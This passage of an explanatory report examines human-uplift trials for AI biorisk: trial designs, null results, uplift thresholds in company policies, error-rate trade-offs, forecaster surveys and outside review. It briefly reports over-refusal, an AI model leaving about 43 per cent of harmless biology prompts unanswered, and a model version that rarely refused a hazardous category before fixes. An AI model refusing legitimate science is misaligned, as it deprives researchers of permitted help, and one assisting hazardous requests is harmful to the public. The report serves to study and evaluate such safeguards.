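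The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with the 700 people needed to detect a doubling of the success rate would cost $8.7 million, though the actual cost would be lower because, as Righetti notes, most of the costs are fixed. Righetti also says that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can choose among the models, but estimating each model's effect separately requires a separate group of participants for each.

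Learning how well the quick tests predict uplift would also take time. High scores on the written tests of early 2025 did not lead to more beginners completing the core sequence that summer, but newer tests may predict better. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. But two trials a year would provide only two comparisons between test scores and uplift, or four if each trial had separate arms for a stronger and a weaker model.

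### Other ways to keep up with new models

Researchers have several alternatives, each of which gives up something different.

| Design | Main advantage | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials every six months with quick tests in between | Regular checks on whether quick tests predict uplift | Timely trial evidence on new models |
| A frozen model version | A clear estimate for one model | The effect of switching to newer models |
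| Continuous enrolment | Some evidence about every new model | Precision, because few people use each one |
| A staggered rollout | Cheap data on ordinary users | Evidence about attackers, and the control group once everyone has access |
| Replaying old questions on a new model | Results within days | New follow-up questions and all physical work |

Freezing a version works only if the provider keeps everything that affects its answers the same, including filters and hidden instructions. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that they want providers to guarantee this for the length of a study. They also suggested secure research environments where researchers could use a stored version without its public release. A frozen version is most suitable before an irreversible release, because the company can test exactly what it plans to publish, but it would have to delay the release until the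 results arrived.

A permanent laboratory could use continuous enrolment, admitting new participants as companies release new models. Righetti mentions this as an option for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. If six people joined each arm every week for a year, each arm would have 312 people. But if a new model replaced the old one every three months, only 78 people would use each model, about as many as in the laboratory trial's AI arm. Each person would also have to keep the model they started with for eight weeks, so researchers would still need temporarily frozen versions. They could compare every model's users with controls from the whole year, provided they check that changes to the internet have not made the task easier.

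Staggered rollouts take little extra effort because companies often introduce products in phases anyway. If Microsoft had randomly chosen which teams got the coding agents first, its researchers could have used a randomised control group instead of a synthetic one. However, the comparison ends once everyone has access, so it cannot measure effects that take a year to appear. A company could also stagger access among approved biologists and measure their legitimate laboratory work, which would provide some of the missing evidence on experts.

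Replaying old questions is the fastest option because researchers already have the conversations. Researchers used this method to find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held back the laboratory participants. The first question in a conversation gives a fair comparison, but later ones depend on the old model's answers. If the old model told someone to use the wrong pieces of DNA, that person might spend a week asking why the experiment failed. With better advice at the start, they would have asked about something else.

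Researchers could have an AI system simulate the beginner and continue the conversation from the new answer. But a simulated beginner might ask clearer questions than a real one, and it could not make physical mistakes such as spilling a sample. Replays are most useful as a quick test between trials, because they use questions from real beginners, including the badly worded ones that expert-written tests tend to leave out.

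## From a trial result to a decision about risk

A trial that finds no significant difference between people with AI and people without it usually doesn't show that the AI gives no dangerous uplift, though readers often take it that way. "Not significant" means that luck alone could fairly easily produce a gap as large as the one observed. A real benefit could often produce the same gap, especially in a small trial.

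### What a null result can rule out

Suppose none of the 75 people in an AI arm completes the task. The true success rate could still be about 4 per cent, since at 3.9 per cent the chance that all 75 would fail is 0.961⁷⁵, or about 5 per cent. A common shortcut for estimating this rate is to divide 3 by the number of people. If 1,000 people tried the task with AI, about 40 might succeed.

Researchers can get a more useful answer if they decide before the trial how much uplift would matter, then check whether the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that amount. In the table, that amount is 5 percentage points.

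| Estimated uplift (95% interval) | Significant? | Conclusion about a 5-point uplift |
|---|---|---|
| +1 point (−1 to +3) | No | The trial rules it out |
| +3 points (+2 to +4) | Yes | The trial rules it out, though AI does help |
| +4 points (−4 to +12) | No | The trial cannot tell |
| +12 points (+7 to +17) | Yes | The uplift is at least that large |

Two of these results are not significant, but only the one with the narrow interval is reassuring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends setting such thresholds before the analysis. It also suggests equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to ignore.

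Officials can set the threshold from the number of attempts they expect and the number of extra successes they would accept. Suppose they expect 100 people a year to attempt a dangerous project with a model's help, and would accept at most one extra success in ten years. The threshold is then one in 1,000 attempts, or 0.1 percentage points. Even if nobody in the trial's AI arm succeeded, that arm would need about 3,000 people to rule out an uplift that small.

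The trial's task is usually only part of the project, so a smaller trial can be enough. If 5 per cent of the people who can do the task could also finish the project, the threshold for the task rises to 2 percentage points, and a trial of 150 people with no successes would be enough. Both the number of attempts and the 5 per cent are guesses, but if officials write them down, other people can see which one the decision depends on.

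### Absolute and relative uplift

The conclusion drawn from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues can depend on whether the threshold is expressed as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio. For completing the core sequence, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. This rules out an uplift of 15 points, which Righetti of METR gives as an example of the larger uplift that a future trial might find. It does not rule out a doubling of the success rate, because the interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62. A company that set its threshold after seeing these results could therefore choose the measure that supported the conclusion it wanted.

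Suppose AI raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent at a hard task, and from 40 to 60 per cent at an easier one. A company that restricts models when they increase the success rate at least fivefold would act only on the hard task, whereas a threshold of 15 percentage points would lead it to act only on the easier one. For every 1,000 attempts, AI adds four successes at the hard task and 200 at the easier one.

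If these figures described a whole dangerous project, the absolute increase would be the better guide, because it counts the extra successes. Usually they describe a proxy task in a laboratory that the researchers have equipped. The ratio is then more likely to carry over to the real project, provided AI doesn't help with the steps left out. Officials could combine the trial's ratio with a separate estimate of how often attackers succeed now:

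extra successes = attempts × current success rate × (risk ratio − 1)

With 200 attempts, a current success rate of 0.5 per cent and a risk ratio of 2.62, AI would add about 1.6 successes. If the current rate is 0.01 per cent, it would add only about 0.03. The trial cannot measure the current rate, so officials need other evidence, such as the record of past attacks.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

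Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number for dangerous uplift in its main safety policy. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons. Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy does include a number for AI research, where one test is whether automation has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

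According to an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the equivalent level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. The wording may soon change. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. In a separate governance document, OpenAI defines serious harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But that definition doesn't specify how much a model may increase the likelihood of such harm.

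There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, because a number means little until researchers have chosen an endpoint. A fivefold increase in completed projects is very different from a fivefold increase in rubric points. Anthropic has used fivefold uplift as the threshold for its highest level of concern, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), a post on an anonymous website. Some trials could never reach that figure. In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, the control arm averaged 37 per cent of the available rubric points, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have produced a ratio of only 2.7.

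Amazon's study has a much more explicit rule. Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" if at least one measure of plan quality passes two tests. The difference must be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after a correction for multiple comparisons, and it must be at least 10 per cent of the measure's range. The measure must pass both tests for plans that people wrote from scratch with AI and for plans they revised with it.

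By this rule, the model gave material uplift in the radiological field but not in the chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Amazon then added training and filters to address this, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team retested it.

Gupta and colleagues propose a rule that has the merit of being checkable by other people, but it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. A model passes unless the trial shows uplift, and small trials rarely detect uplift even when it exists. A company could therefore make its model more likely to pass by recruiting fewer people. If the company instead had to show that uplift was below a threshold, a small trial would be inconclusive and the company would have a reason to run a larger one. The rule is also too lenient because a model fails only if it provides uplift in both writing and revising plans. An attacker who can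 write a good plan from scratch with the model's help doesn't need help revising a bad one.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates good reporting with an invented company that raises a model's risk level if the model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices. The example shows how to state a rule in advance, but the rule would be a poor one to copy because no amount of uplift would be enough by itself to raise the risk level.

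### Error rates when a missed danger costs more

A company can also allow for the greater cost of a missed danger by changing how much evidence it needs before it acts. Let π be the probability, before the trial, that a model gives dangerous uplift. Let α be the chance that the trial raises a false alarm about a harmless model, and β the chance that it misses a dangerous one. As before, c is the cost of a needless restriction and L the cost of a missed danger:

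average cost = π × β × L + (1 − π) × α × c

For a trial of a given size, a lower α means a higher β. Suppose the trial has 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, one model in ten is dangerous, and a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a needless restriction.

| When the company restricts the model | False alarms (α) | Missed dangers (β) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
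| AI arm better, P < 0.005 | 0.25% | 50% | 2.5c |
| AI arm better, P < 0.05 | 2.5% | 20% | 1.0c |
| AI arm better, P < 0.43 | 22% | 2% | 0.3c |
| Always, without a trial | 100% | 0% | 0.9c |

Under these assumptions, the cut-off of 0.43 gives the lowest average loss, less than a third of the loss under the usual rule, although it would be absurd in a study of office writing. The usual rule does slightly worse than restricting every model without running a trial. With the 0.005 threshold that the 2026 guidelines recommend for novel claims, the company would miss half of the dangerous models.

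These results depend heavily on π. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the best cut-off is about 0.10, much closer to the usual one. Companies can keep the usual standard for scientific claims if they use a separate rule for safeguards. Researchers could then truthfully report that they have not shown uplift, while the company still restricts the model.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had proof that they were needed, calling this a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

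### The cost of restricting useful science

Precaution does harm if it stops scientists from getting answers. The Anthropic model that became more permissive in SecureBio's regular tests in autumn 2026 still left about 43 per cent of the harmless biology prompts unanswered. The most useful abilities can also be the hardest to restrict without harming research. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an OpenAI model that gave experts meaningful help with "dual-use" tasks, which have both beneficial and harmful applications. If a company blocks that help for everyone, people working on vaccines lose it too.

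Companies can reduce c by making restrictions more selective. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass its filters, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes a programme, announced in May 2026, that supports trusted developers working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness. These schemes make it easier to justify restricting everyone else when the evidence is weaker. They are less helpful to students and small laboratories that have trouble proving who they are, and they do not protect against insiders at approved institutions.

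Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters probably take months to develop. Using them early also gives a company time to find out which legitimate questions they block. A company that waits until a trial shows uplift may have to choose between delaying its model and rushing out a crude filter.

### What 77 forecasters expected

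A company that wants to set π and L has to ask people for their judgement, preferably before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the laboratory trial. It asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

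| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, possibly because virologists have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. But the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence about who forecasts best.

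The forecasts also show that the trial was more informative than its wide interval suggests. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people in the AI arm would have been about one in a million. Even if the rate had been 16 per cent, as the superforecasters predicted, that chance would have been about 0.3 per cent. The trial clearly contradicted what most of the forecasters expected. If their forecasts had not been recorded, many of them might have said afterwards that they had never expected much from AI.

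The institute also asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of them said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus. This convergence may be partly conformity, since the forecasters had also seen one another's answers.

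They then considered a repeat of the trial in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. This fivefold uplift raised the median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The estimate rose less than fivefold, presumably because much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents and trained people. If AI multiplied only one part of the risk by five, that part would have to be about a third of the original risk to produce this increase.

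Answers like these help to give L a rough value. An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk, multiplied by $1 trillion, is an expected loss of $4 billion in one year, which a company could compare with the cost of its safeguards. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and one year's outcome can't show whether a forecast of 0.3 per cent was right. Forecasts of the trial's results can be checked, though. The 15 people who did best on such questions gave lower estimates of the outbreak risk, at 0.18 per cent before the result and 0.10 per cent after it.

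The median forecast for a repeat of the trial with newer models in 2026 was a 7 per cent success rate with AI, and 11 per cent for a repeat in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave figures between 6 and 7.5 per cent for 2026, a narrow range given that the first trial was compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. If a new trial found 25 per cent, these forecasts would make it hard to dismiss the result as expected.

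### Publishing enough for others to check

Advance thresholds and forecasts are useful to outsiders only if researchers publish them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic. STREAM is an attempt to make such reports easier to judge. It has 28 criteria, and a report has to satisfy every one to count as detailed enough for independent scrutiny. Several concern the decision:

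- which results would have changed the company's conclusion, and whether it registered them beforehand
- how long the safety team had to consider the results before release
- whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant
- how much the model might improve over the next three to six months, or one to two years if people can download it.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with the STREAM standard, which did not yet exist when the companies wrote them. Gupta and colleagues say that no report has met all the criteria. Meeting them all would not show that a model is safe, because STREAM measures how clearly a company describes its tests, not how good the tests are. Its advice on uplift trials is only preliminary, but one useful recommendation is to state what a trial lacked the statistical power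 to show.

The 2026 trial guidelines cover uplift trials directly, with 33 recommendations. They recommend that researchers preregister, which means filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data, and then report every departure from the plan. For an uplift trial, the plan should name the primary endpoint, the threshold, and what the company will do if the interval includes that threshold. Researchers can still make sensible changes after preregistering. Hong and colleagues had good reasons to lower their target for virus production, and a dated record of such changes lets readers judge the reasons.

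The guidelines also describe four levels of openness. Researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, then let an independent party verify them. At the highest level, other teams repeat the analysis or the whole study. The guidelines cite research in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74 per cent of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original study, but only 34 per cent closely matched its estimate. This is a concern for anyone who plans to compare an estimate with a numerical threshold. A second reading of the laboratory trial's records has already roughly halved the number of people thought to have a workable plan for DNA assembly.

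Sharing everything would be reckless in some uplift trials. The guidelines recommend putting participants' data, study materials and AI prompts in public archives, which suits a study of programmers but not a collection of attack plans. Researchers can still safely publish a good deal:

- the number of people in each arm and how many succeeded
- confidence intervals and the threshold
- who took part and what each arm could use
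- how the graders worked and how often they agreed
- the analysis code, if it reveals nothing about the task.

The company can instead give the plans, the conversations with the AI and the detailed rubric to an independent reviewer. STREAM recommends giving sensitive details to a body such as a government AI safety institute and publishing that body's statement about them. The reviewer should also judge whether the company has withheld too much, since it can use safety as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

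Outside reviewers sometimes disagree with a company in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR had access to some unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim.

Reviewers can also get a problem fixed before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests in one hazardous category when tested without its outer filters. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. The reviewers delivered their final report 18 days after first getting access and four days before the public release. Those 18 days were enough to find a weak safeguard, but far too few to run a laboratory trial or reanalyse one carefully.

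Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the report. A worrying biological result would not trigger the requirement, although a trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at any time. Anthropic could close this gap by also requiring a review whenever an uplift trial fails to rule out the amount of uplift the company had said would matter.
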